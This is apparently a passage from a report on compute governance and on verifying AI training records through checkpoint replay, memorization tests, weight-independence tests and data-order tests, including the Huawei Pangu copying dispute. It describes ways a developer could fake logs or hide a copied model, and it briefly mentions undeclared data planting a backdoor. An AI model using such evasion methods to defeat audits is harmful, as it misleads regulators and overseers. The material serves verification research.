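A regulator can use a training record to recompute the size of a reported run from the number of weights and tokens, but a developer that wanted to avoid the rule would not report the run. Customer checks by cloud providers could help find unreported runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that sellers of computing power identify their buyers, much as banks identify account holders, and that a global registry track compute, with a documented chain of custody for chips.

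Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would take about 24,500 B200s at Solar Open's speed, and a provider would almost certainly notice a customer that large. But the customer could split the order evenly among ten providers, and then only a registry that added up the orders would show the total. The registry would list only names, chips and hours, so the regulator would have to ask the customer for a training record to learn what the chips had computed.

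Export conditions could extend this leverage to developers abroad. So far the United States has mainly used it to refuse sales, which produces no training records. Its October 2022 controls denied high-performance chips to China, partly because, as Shavit recounts, officials feared that buyers might use them for weapons or human rights abuses. Shavit suggests that if the two governments could agree on acceptable uses and verify them, they might be able to reverse some restrictions. Under such an agreement, Chinese developers would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would compare it with traces stored by the chips.

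That is still a design, which Shavit presents as a list of problems to solve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of policies that rely on chips, criticizes existing proposals for assuming, without demonstrating, that the necessary technology works. Governments can already refuse a sale or a subsidy, but it is much less clear that they could reliably inspect how a foreign buyer used a chip.

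### Where the leverage runs out

A condition on government GPUs binds only the developers who want those GPUs. Naver declined to apply again after South Korea removed the company from its program, and a developer that buys its own chips doesn't have to meet the condition. The government's accounts may also be incomplete if it pays for only half of a training run, because the company may do other work on GPUs that those accounts don't cover. The subsidized hours are therefore only a minimum for the company's total GPU use.

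Training abroad is a much bigger problem for safety rules than for subsidies. A funding agency can require a recipient to hand over its training record wherever it rented the GPUs, and can refuse to pay if it does not. NEDO even asks applicants, on its application form, what exchange rate they expect if they pay for computing in a foreign currency. A safety regulator has no such leverage over a developer that moves its whole training run to another country, and it cannot send inspectors there without that country's consent.

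The leverage also weakens as training needs fewer chips in one place. Rahman notes that advances in distributed training have made it more feasible to combine scattered hardware for large runs. Shavit writes that buyers already own hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme requires, and that governments may be unable to locate them. Both problems matter little for a program meant only to find out what its own recipients did.

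Starting from somebody else's weights reduces the need for GPUs much more. In the calculation for Rakuten's model, further training on 100 billion tokens took about one two-hundredth of the computation needed to train from scratch. The companies that depend most on foreign weights may therefore have the least need for the government's GPUs. A subsidy condition can still apply to them if they want the money or the official label, as Rakuten apparently did, but a rule based on the size of the run would not cover them. Shavit accepts this limit for his own scheme, which would not cover fine-tuning existing models on a few consumer GPUs.

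China may also develop its own chip industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a rival chip ecosystem as inevitable and predicts that controls on computing will then stop working as a foreign policy tool. That would make export conditions less valuable, but a government could still attach conditions to GPUs it pays for.

### Do the conditions distort research or favor large companies?

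A rule against foreign weights can waste money. The best open models are free, and a company that has to train from scratch may spend months of GPU time catching up with a model it could have downloaded. GENIAC's draft terms let companies avoid this, which seems reasonable for a program meant mainly to produce useful Japanese applications. South Korea was paying for the experience of building a model, so letting companies start from foreign weights would have defeated part of its purpose. A government could also allow foreign weights and ask only that companies name them, which would have avoided most of the trouble over Rakuten.

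Conditions can also steer research toward whatever the evaluators measure. Teams that have to show a high benchmark score every year have less reason to try an unusual design. Asking for training records might ease this a little, because a well-documented failure would still give the government something useful. But it could also make engineers more cautious if they expect officials to count every failed run as waste.

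The worry about large companies is partly that a firm with lawyers and a data-management team can meet almost any documentation rule, while a start-up may have to take an engineer off the model to do so. Storage costs little compared with GPUs. At an assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, the 520 TB for 360 full checkpoints of Solar Open would cost roughly $10,000 a month, while 1,000 B200s at $7 an hour each would cost about $5 million a month. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 35 TB, or $700 a month. The program could pay for storage, and GENIAC's draft terms already cover computing costs other than GPUs.

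Staff time is harder to subsidize, though Marin managed with ten full-time employees. A government could ask small teams for less, perhaps a log, the first checkpoint and a few later ones, and require the full transcript only from recipients with thousands of GPUs.

The size of the awards probably favors large companies more than the record-keeping does. NEDO budgeted about 10 billion yen for all the projects in its 2026 GENIAC call, while the SoftBank-led consortium gets nearly 40 times as much in its first year. Established developers also have an advantage if they can start from their own earlier models, as Upstage did with Solar Open 2, while newcomers have to start from random weights.

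*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* objects more generally that controls on computing, which governments have used to limit or deny access to advanced AI, are even less suitable for domestic rules. This is a serious argument against requiring every developer to get permission for a large training run, but a weaker one against a subsidy, because a company that dislikes the terms can turn down the GPUs and keep its records private.

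## How can an outsider check a log by repeating parts of the training?

A verifier can load a checkpoint from the training record, repeat the next few steps with the same data and settings, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating about 3 percent of a run this way will probably expose a record that is false in many places but miss a single false segment, so the verifier also needs tests that need less computation and cover the whole run. Researchers have tried such methods on models with up to about 4 billion parameters, but there seems to be no published test on a model as large as Solar Open.

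### From deposit to verdict

During training, the developer computes a hash of each checkpoint file it saves and either publishes the hash or deposits it with the verifier. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. It serves as a commitment because nobody can work out the weights from it, but it will no longer match if the developer later replaces the file.

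A developer with thousands of checkpoints can combine their hashes in a Merkle tree. The developer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the developer to every file in the tree. To prove that a checkpoint is one of 10,000 in the tree, the developer gives the verifier the file and about 14 other hashes, and the verifier recomputes the root from them.

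The commitments also have to cover the data, code and settings. Otherwise the developer could wait to see which segments the verifier picked, then decide what data to declare for them.

After training, the developer hands over the transcript, in confidence if necessary. The check then has five steps:

1. The verifier recomputes the hashes of the files and compares them with the deposited ones.
2. It checks the starting weights, and checks that the last checkpoint contains the weights of the finished model.
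3. It draws segments at random.
4. For each one, it loads the first checkpoint, including the optimizer's averages, and trains on the recorded batches with the recorded settings.
5. It compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment and accepts the segment if the difference is within a tolerance.

The random draw must come after the deposit. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) computes it from the deposited hashes and a public random value that appears only afterwards, so neither side can control the result. In this scheme, the file that ends one segment also begins the next, and the last file must match the model the developer delivers. This ties the record to the finished model, which Upstage's on-screen curves could not do.

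Checking the hashes alone establishes very little, because a false checkpoint also has a valid hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that links hashes from the initial weights to the final ones, and acknowledges that an intact ledger does not show that anyone carried out the training correctly.

### The condition for accepting a segment

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure that most later replay schemes build on. Its purpose is to let a developer prove that it did the work of training a model, for example when two parties claim the same one.

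Let Wₜ be the recorded weights at step t, and k the number of steps between checkpoints. The verifier starts from Wₜ, repeats k steps and arrives at its own weights, W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance has to lie between two measured distances:

largest error in an honest replay < δ < distance between two independently trained models

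To find an upper limit for the tolerance, Jia and colleagues measured the distance between two models trained with the same architecture and dataset but different starting weights and data order. The tolerance must be well below that distance, or an unrelated model could pass, but no lower than the error that arises when honest training is repeated, or honest developers would fail the check.

Researchers tested this kind of check on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, two small image classifiers, each trained for 200 passes over 50,000 images. When they repeated ResNet-20's training one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.1 percent of the distance between independently trained models. When they repeated the entire run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, the error was about 95 percent of that distance, so even an honest repeat ended up almost as far from the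 original as an unrelated model. A verifier therefore repeats short segments and starts each one from the developer's own checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues also tested the starting weights. Developers draw these from a known distribution, so the verifier can use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each layer's values with the distribution the developer claims. On average, ResNet-20 failed the test after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were barely better than guessing. Regenerating the weights from the seed is stricter because it checks every weight, not just the overall distribution.

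A model that starts from earlier weights needs a valid proof for those weights too. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust, and a verifier would need one for Solar Open 2.

To save computation, the Proof-of-Learning verifier replayed only the largest weight changes in each pass over the data. Choi and colleagues report that later researchers found ways to cheat the scheme. It is now mainly of historical interest, though newer work still uses its acceptance condition.

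### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds the two 0.4s to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, and training involves an enormous number of additions.

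Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* why different types of GPU add numbers in different orders. GPU types have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so they divide the same calculation differently. Their memory systems also differ, and delays in fetching data change which part of a calculation finishes first.

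*OPEN-1B* points out that an ordinary data loader may deliver batches in a different order when the number of GPUs changes. A verifier with a smaller cluster could then train on the wrong examples without noticing, and the resulting difference would be much larger than rounding error. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU and a CPU.

Standard software settings help only partly. PyTorch, the most common training library, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. When Jia and colleagues turned on deterministic operations, the error from repeating the whole ResNet-20 training run fell from 95 to 57 percent of the distance between independently trained models. But accuracy also fell by more than a percentage point, and the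 error for ResNet-50 did not fall.

A verifier that cannot remove these differences has to measure them. Su and colleagues' method does this for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Before the provider begins, someone trains the model honestly for a short stretch and replays that stretch on several types of GPU. The researchers used nine types from Nvidia and one from AMD. They recorded how far the gradients differed, set limits from those differences, and tripled the limits for safety. They compare gradients rather than weights because clipping and scaling can hide a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also compare the whole spread of differences, since an average could hide a large change in a few places.

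They tested the limits on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and on three smaller or older models for text and images. Before they added the safety factor, the limits rejected at most 0.433 percent of 3,000 honest steps. With the factor added, they applied limits from one setup to others with different data, input lengths or GPUs. These limits rejected 0.055 percent of honest segments on average and 1.1 percent in the worst case.

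Even these small error rates matter because a verifier checks many segments. If errors are independent and each honest segment has a 0.433 percent chance of failing, at least one of 300 will fail in about 73 percent of audits. With a 0.055 percent chance, this happens in about 15 percent of audits. The verifier should therefore replay a failed segment, preferably on the developer's type of hardware, before anyone accuses the developer of lying. The researchers who retrained Ai2's 150-million-parameter model needed a second run for the same reason.

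### How many segments to check

If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier replays k of them at random, the probability that it finds at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for invented segments and reports measurements that roughly agree with it. The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments will be drawn and that replaying a false segment always exposes it.

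If 1 percent of the segments are false, a verifier who replays 300 of them will find at least one false segment with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, that probability falls to about 3 percent.

Shorter segments greatly reduce the computation needed in the first case. Repeating 300 segments means repeating 83 percent of the run if there are 360 checkpoints, but only 3 percent if there are 10,000. For Solar Open, 3 percent would take about two days on Upstage's 480 GPUs. Shorter segments do not make a single false segment easier to find, because the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats. A 95 percent chance therefore requires repeating 95 percent of the training.

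A single false segment can make a whole log misleading. If a developer secretly started from someone else's weights but trained honestly from then on, every later segment would pass the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same problem in records that join pieces of different runs. Random sampling is unlikely to select the segments where the pieces join, so the paper recommends running tests that need little compute on every segment.

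The verifier should therefore always check the starting weights and every break in the record. The simplest way to look for breaks is to measure how far the weights moved from one checkpoint to the next and replay any segment with an unusually large change. Some breaks are legitimate, such as when Marin changed its model's architecture or Ai2 merged two copies of Olmo 3. The verifier can check these by rerunning the developer's conversion or merging program.

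A developer without room for 10,000 full checkpoints could use a method from Nguyen and colleagues. The developer deposits one Merkle root after each pass over the data, the verifier immediately draws its segments from that pass, and the developer can then delete the rest. Large language models are often trained for less than one full pass, so their developers would have to use blocks of steps instead. The verifier would need to look for breaks in each block before the developer deleted it. For Solar Open, keeping 300 segments would take about 500 TB. Nguyen and colleagues caution that revealing a fixed total of draws one pass at a time weakens the check.

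Their results show why a log alone is not enough. They built a detector that checked every step for anomalies in 13 gradient and weight statistics, plus one statistic for each layer. It caught some kinds of tampering when the tampering was strong enough. But neither it nor the other statistical detectors they tried could distinguish honest runs from invented ones that contained genuine statistics, whereas replay could. The models had no more than 500,000 parameters, but there is little reason to expect a larger model's statistics to be harder to copy.

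### Proof-of-Training-Data

In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter check called Proof-of-Training-Data. Proof-of-Learning was meant to stop someone from claiming a model without doing the work of training it. Proof-of-Training-Data is meant to catch a developer that may have done all the work, but used data that broke a rule and now claims to have used other data. The researchers assume that the developer can use as much computing power as is feasible to support the lie, but will lie only if it is unlikely to get caught.

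The protocol aims to ensure that the checkpoints came from training on the declared data. It also aims to prevent the developer from finding a different dataset on which honest training would produce the same final weights.

#### Fixing the seed and the data order

For the second aim, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose its starting weights and data order. The developer has to compute its random seed from the dataset:

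seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer picks r, a 32-bit number, so it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples.

The seed is computed from the hashes of the training examples, so changing one letter in one document changes the seed, the random starting weights and the order of the examples. A developer therefore cannot choose the final weights first and then arrange the data to produce them. The verifier needs only the hashes to recompute the seed. It can also use the last examples in the order as a held-out set, which the developer must not train on.

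The dataset has to be final before training starts, so Upstage could not have used the scheme unchanged, because its software filtered documents during training. But Choi and colleagues allow data to arrive in stages, with a new seed for each, so Upstage could have filtered the data for each phase in advance and computed a seed for that phase.

#### Testing what the model has just seen

A language model usually predicts text from its recent training better than similar text that it has never seen. Choi and colleagues use this to test whether each checkpoint really came from the data that the developer lists for it. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define

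M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

A higher M means the model fits d unusually well. If the developer trained on d between two checkpoints, M should rise from the first to the second and then slowly decline as the model trains on other text. The verifier only has to run the model on a small sample from each segment, so it can test every segment.

To test this, the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps over 18,000 steps. On average, the model fitted each segment's text best at the checkpoint right after it. When the researchers assigned the text to segments in a different order, the pattern disappeared. They also examined EleutherAI's Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, because EleutherAI had published the exact data order. The effect was stronger in larger models but seemed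 weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

The method can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose for each held-out text and finds the level that 10 percent of these texts fall below. If the developer trained on a whole segment, far fewer than 10 percent of its texts should fall below that level. If 5 percent do, the ratio is 5/10, so the developer skipped at most about half of the segment. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The estimate consistently distinguished even a 5 percent omission from none.

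They then simulated other false records:

- In one record, they joined two separate runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the text from before it.
- In another, they calculated intermediate checkpoints instead of training them. The validation loss looked normal, but a sample of 1 percent of the data was enough to show that the usual memory pattern was missing.
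- They also trained on extra data that the record did not list, either 50 percent more of the same kind or 5 percent more from GitHub. The memory test missed this because the verifier cannot test text it does not have. The weights moved further than usual in the affected segment, however, and replaying it showed the mismatch.

With a 1 percent sample, the new tests cost 1.3 percent as much as the original training, not counting any replay.

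Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. The tests can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, which may be enough to break copyright law or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Srivastava and colleagues add that a model may not always fit its recent data better, in which case the memory test would not work. A verifier should probably use the memory test to decide which segments to replay, not as proof that a developer lied.

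### Making replays match exactly

The verifier would not need a tolerance if honest replays always gave identical weights. Srivastava and colleagues achieved identical weights across three types of Nvidia GPU. In their method, the developer trains with more digits than the final model needs and rounds after each layer. This removes most of the small differences between GPUs, but not all. For example, if one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the two runs begin to diverge. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in such close cases, and the verifier copies those choices.

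The researchers trained ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, from random weights and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. The verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. In the prototype, training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The main limitation is the size of the rounding log, which is large because the developer cannot predict which few entries the verifier will need. For GPT-2, the log took at least 18 MB per 512-token step. At that rate, a log for Solar Open's 19.7 trillion tokens would take almost 700 PB, even if Solar Open produced no more intermediate values per token than GPT-2. The method in this form is unsuitable for pretraining a large model.

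Srivastava and colleagues have the verifier repeat the whole run rather than a sample of it. If the trainer and verifier get different hashes for the final checkpoint, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the part where they disagree, and keep halving. With 10,000 checkpoints, they need about 14 comparisons to find the first segment that differs. A judge with little computing power can then repeat that segment and decide who is right.

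*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows a dispute further, to a single training step and then to a single mathematical operation within it. Several providers train the same model, and the client gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest. This may suit small jobs, but a government is unlikely to pay two companies to pretrain the same large model just to compare the results.

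Their other contribution, a software library called RepOps, is more useful for checking records. It makes every supported GPU add numbers in the same order, which removes the need for a rounding log but prevents each GPU from using its fastest method. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 took about 60 percent longer with RepOps.

Developers at Gensyn used RepOps to pretrain OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. An auditor can replay any of its training steps on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The developers released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, along with the data, code and auditing software. They hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. This would solve the sampling problem, but only if enough people took part and somebody tracked which steps remained unchecked.

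*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek, a frontier developer, made the training software for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic from end to end. The same machines should therefore give the same result each time. Other hardware might not, so an outside verifier might need the same kind of GPUs and software.

Even when the software is exact, a mismatch does not prove dishonesty. GPUs sometimes make errors without reporting them, and the wrong values end up in the checkpoint. A hash cannot reveal these errors because it is computed from whatever the machine saved. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a system that finds such faults by replaying parts of a developer's own pretraining, and resumes a failed run only from checkpoints that the replays support. Developers therefore have their own reason to build replay tools, which could make later audits easier.

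### Costs and the largest models tested

The published tests differ in what they repeat, so their costs are not directly comparable.

| Work | Largest model tested | What the verifier compares | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-50, 23 million parameters | Weights, within a tolerance | Depends on the number of segments |
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2, 124 million; memory tests on Pythia, up to 1 billion | Fit to recent data; weights, within a tolerance | 1.3% of training, plus any replay |
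| Srivastava and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2, 117 million, fine-tuning | Identical weights | A full repeat, at 1.3–1.7 times the usual duration |
| Arun and colleagues, 2025 | Llama, 1 billion | Identical results | About 60% more time per run, and at least two runs |
| Su and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-4B, with up to about 1 billion parameters in training | Gradients, within a tolerance | 14.3% more computing |
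| *OPEN-1B*, 2026 | 1.61 billion, full pretraining | Identical bits | Shared among many auditors |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | 500,000 | Gradient statistics; weights, within a tolerance | 1.5–2.3 retrainings, mostly for a reference run |

Solar Open has more than 60 times as many parameters as the largest model covered here that a developer pretrained for exact replay. Its mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic might also make honest replays differ more. To set a reliable tolerance for such a run, someone must first replay some of it honestly.

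If the methods did scale, an audit would be affordable. The memory tests would take about 21 hours on Upstage's 480 GPUs, assuming that they still needed 1.3 percent as much computation as training, and 300 short replays would take another two days. At $7 per GPU-hour, the audit would cost about $230,000, compared with $5.3 million for the main pretraining run. Cryptographic proofs would not need a tolerance, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the computation they prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also describes the computation they need as prohibitive for the full training of a large language model.

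If the developer has saved too few checkpoints, the verifier can ask it to repeat a chosen segment and save more often. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this several times, until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to replay. This would save storage, but the developer would have to use GPU time after training, and it could not commit to the exact new checkpoints until it had produced them.

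The verifier also needs suitable hardware and a working copy of the developer's software. Setting these up could take more staff time than the replay itself. Upstage's engineers, for example, patched a compiler by hand to get their GPUs working. A government that supplies the GPUs can make this easier by reserving the same cluster for a few days after training and having the developer leave its software in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says partial replay can verify practically all properties of a training run, including the architecture, settings and data, if the operator provides the entire transcript.

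## What evidence outside the log can it be compared with?

A verifier can compare a log with the finished weights, with the way the model responds to its training text, and with records from the machines that trained it. Most of these checks require far less computation than replaying the training, and some need no cooperation from the developer. But each covers only part of a log, and a developer that knows which check to expect can sometimes evade it.

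### Testing whether two models started independently

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to test whether a model supposedly trained from scratch began as someone else's model. A verifier needs only the weights of both models.

The test's null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence may lead the tester to reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights. Everything else can be the same, including the architecture and the training data. Two models count as independent even if one was distilled from the other, that is, trained on the other's outputs. The test therefore fits the technical meaning of "from scratch", but not the broader meanings in the Korean policy debate.

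A raw similarity score is hard to interpret because it is unclear how similar two independent models should be. Ko guessed that the similarity between independent models' LayerNorm gains would be 0.38, but it was above 0.9. Zhu and colleagues work out the expected similarity from the models themselves instead of guessing.

One comparison uses the fact that the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of small calculations inside each layer, is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the units and moves the connected weights with them, the model's outputs stay the same. Random initialization does not favor any order, and ordinary optimizers treat every unit alike, so training could just as easily have produced the shuffled model.

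The basic test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar model A is to model B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again, T times in total.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A is.

The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the original order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled copies, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If B descends from A, the 57th unit in a layer of B usually still resembles the 57th unit in the same layer of A. Shuffling destroys that match, so the original scores higher than all the copies. With 99 shuffles, p is then 0.01, the lowest possible value.

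A faster version needs no shuffling. For each layer, the verifier pairs every hidden unit in A with a similar one in B and checks whether the paired units tend to be in the same positions. A standard formula turns each layer's result into a p-value, and another combines the p-values from all the layers.

The p-values are valid as long as at least one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way, so a developer can test a rival's model against its own without trusting the rival's claims about it.

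### How well the independence tests work

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share an origin, and the tests identified all of them. In the examples with published figures, the faster tests gave related pairs p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard software can handle. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

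The verifier can choose the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.01, the test will wrongly flag 1 percent of independent pairs, which is too many for someone comparing a new model with 10,000 public ones, since about 100 would be flagged by chance. But the p-values for models that really are related are so small that the verifier could set the threshold at 10⁻¹⁰ and expect one false alarm in a million such audits.

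Two models can also be very similar for innocent reasons. To check for this, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same code, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, and the 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what chance would produce. But the last comparison was after 18 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Solar Open's training.

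Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, but its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of two independently trained models did. Someone who judged by outputs alone could conclude that CodeLlama was trained independently and that the other two were derived from Llama 2.

A positive result does not show which model was copied from the other. If Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3 tested positive, for example, an investigator would have to use their release dates to determine which came first. The test also cannot distinguish direct descent from a shared ancestor.

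### Can a developer hide the copy?

A developer can defeat the basic test by fine-tuning a public model and then shuffling its hidden units. Shuffling doesn't change the model's outputs, but the units are no longer in the same order as those of the original.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In most recent language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, one from a "gate" matrix and one from an "up" matrix. Anyone who shuffles the units must shuffle both matrices in the same way to keep the outputs unchanged. The test pairs the units of the two models twice, once by gate values and once by up values, and checks whether the pairings agree. For independent models, they should agree only by chance.

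This test worked well in practice, though it has no mathematical guarantee. Its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs, and were close to 0 for related pairs. The researchers also tried to defeat it by replacing a layer's hidden units with twice as many new ones and training those to imitate the old layer. They did this to each of the model's 32 layers in turn, and the test detected the relationship every time. Someone may still find a transformation that defeats it, as the researchers did for an earlier method.

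The second test can also find the parts that two models share, even if their architectures differ. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept.

Comparing weights between models would be useful for Solar Open 2. Upstage initialized it from Solar Open 100B but, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, transferred only 5.69 billion weights, or 2.3 percent of the new model. They include the token embeddings, the normalization layers, much of the attention layers and one shared expert per layer. The other 320 experts in each layer started from random values. With so many random weights, the loss probably started high, not low as it would after a full transfer, so the loss curve would be a poor way to detect the inheritance. An evaluator could instead compare the shared experts with those of Solar Open 100B and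 of any foreign model suspected as a source.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Many model fingerprints are measurements without a null hypothesis. In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI used one of them to publicly accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices in every layer. This gave them four sequences per model, with one number per layer. They rescaled each sequence and calculated its Pearson correlation with the matching sequence from another model. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927.

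Huawei was accused of "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B to make Pangu. Pangu uses a mixture of experts and Qwen2.5-14B does not, so Huawei could not have made Pangu by fine-tuning alone. Upcycling usually means copying a model's feed-forward layers several times to make the experts and then continuing to train. The researchers also examined a known case of upcycling within the Qwen family and found that the fingerprint survived, which suggests that the method can detect a real derivative.

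It is less clear how often the method would wrongly implicate a developer. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the baseline is well above zero, possibly because attention weights vary with depth in similar ways in many models. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, although several of those models differ in size and probably did not start from each other's weights. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, which is too few to establish how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927. An ordinary p-value does not solve this, because it treats layers as independent observations although neighboring layers tend to be alike.

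Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim a day later. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that Huawei's code contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team, which, as with Upstage, is evidence of borrowed code but not of borrowed weights.

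The correlation is high enough to justify further investigation, but not to establish copying. The weights of both models are public, so anyone could apply the test that Zhu and colleagues had published five months earlier. Huawei could also have answered with a checkpoint from the first steps of training, which would have been much stronger evidence than a denial.

*AttnDiff* (2026) describes a newer fingerprint, based on how a model's attention shifts when the text contains a contradiction. Related models form clusters on the paper's charts. Before such a method could support an accusation, someone would also need to measure how often it raises false alarms on unrelated models with similar data and designs.

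### Testing whether a model learned from the declared data in the declared order

Even if a model started from random weights, its log may describe a different run. One way to check is to look for traces of the training order in the finished model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) develops a test for such traces.

Like the memory test by Choi and colleagues, it relies on models best remembering the text they were trained on most recently. But it needs only the order of the training data and the final model, or even a fine-tuned version of that model, rather than intermediate checkpoints.

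The verifier picks random passages from the training data and measures the probability the model assigns to each. It then calculates the Spearman correlation, ρ, between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. A model from the run should assign slightly higher probabilities to later passages. If the developer shuffled the data, a model unrelated to the run should show no correlation.

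The effect is tiny, with correlations between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For n passages, the strength of the evidence is roughly

t ≈ ρ × √n

With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a t-statistic of 1, a value that would be exceeded by chance about 16 percent of the time. A million passages give a t-statistic of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Some passages are naturally easier to predict than others, which adds noise. The verifier can reduce this noise by comparing each probability with the one an unrelated reference model assigns to the same passage. This cut the number of passages needed by about a factor of ten.

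In tests of 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Three of the smallest Pythia derivatives had p-values above 10⁻⁵, but they had also become much worse at predicting text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the original models. One OLMo model still showed traces of the training order after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although getting a p-value below 10⁻⁴ required 256 million tokens of text.

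The test also seems to have exposed an error in a published record. EleutherAI's documentation says that one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's memory fits the order of the original dataset instead, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers have often used this model to study how training works. Its loss curve might not have revealed the error, because a model trained on either version would have a plausible curve.

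The test also takes little compute. Reading 256 million tokens with Solar Open would take roughly three GPU-hours at its pretraining speed, compared with two days on 480 GPUs for 300 short replays. Nobody has published such a test on a model of that size, so the number of tokens needed is uncertain.

If a company offers its model only through a paid service, the verifier can estimate the probabilities from the service's text responses. The verifier can also test text of unknown origin, but this requires either several hundred thousand tokens of that text or repeatedly retraining the last part of the run.

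### Why the developer has to commit to the order first

The p-value is valid only if the data order was random and nobody chose it after seeing the model. Otherwise, a developer with a copied model could easily pass the test by sorting a large set of documents so that the ones the model predicts best come last, then presenting this as its training order. A dishonest accuser could do the same with a rival's model to make it look as though the rival had copied the accuser's.

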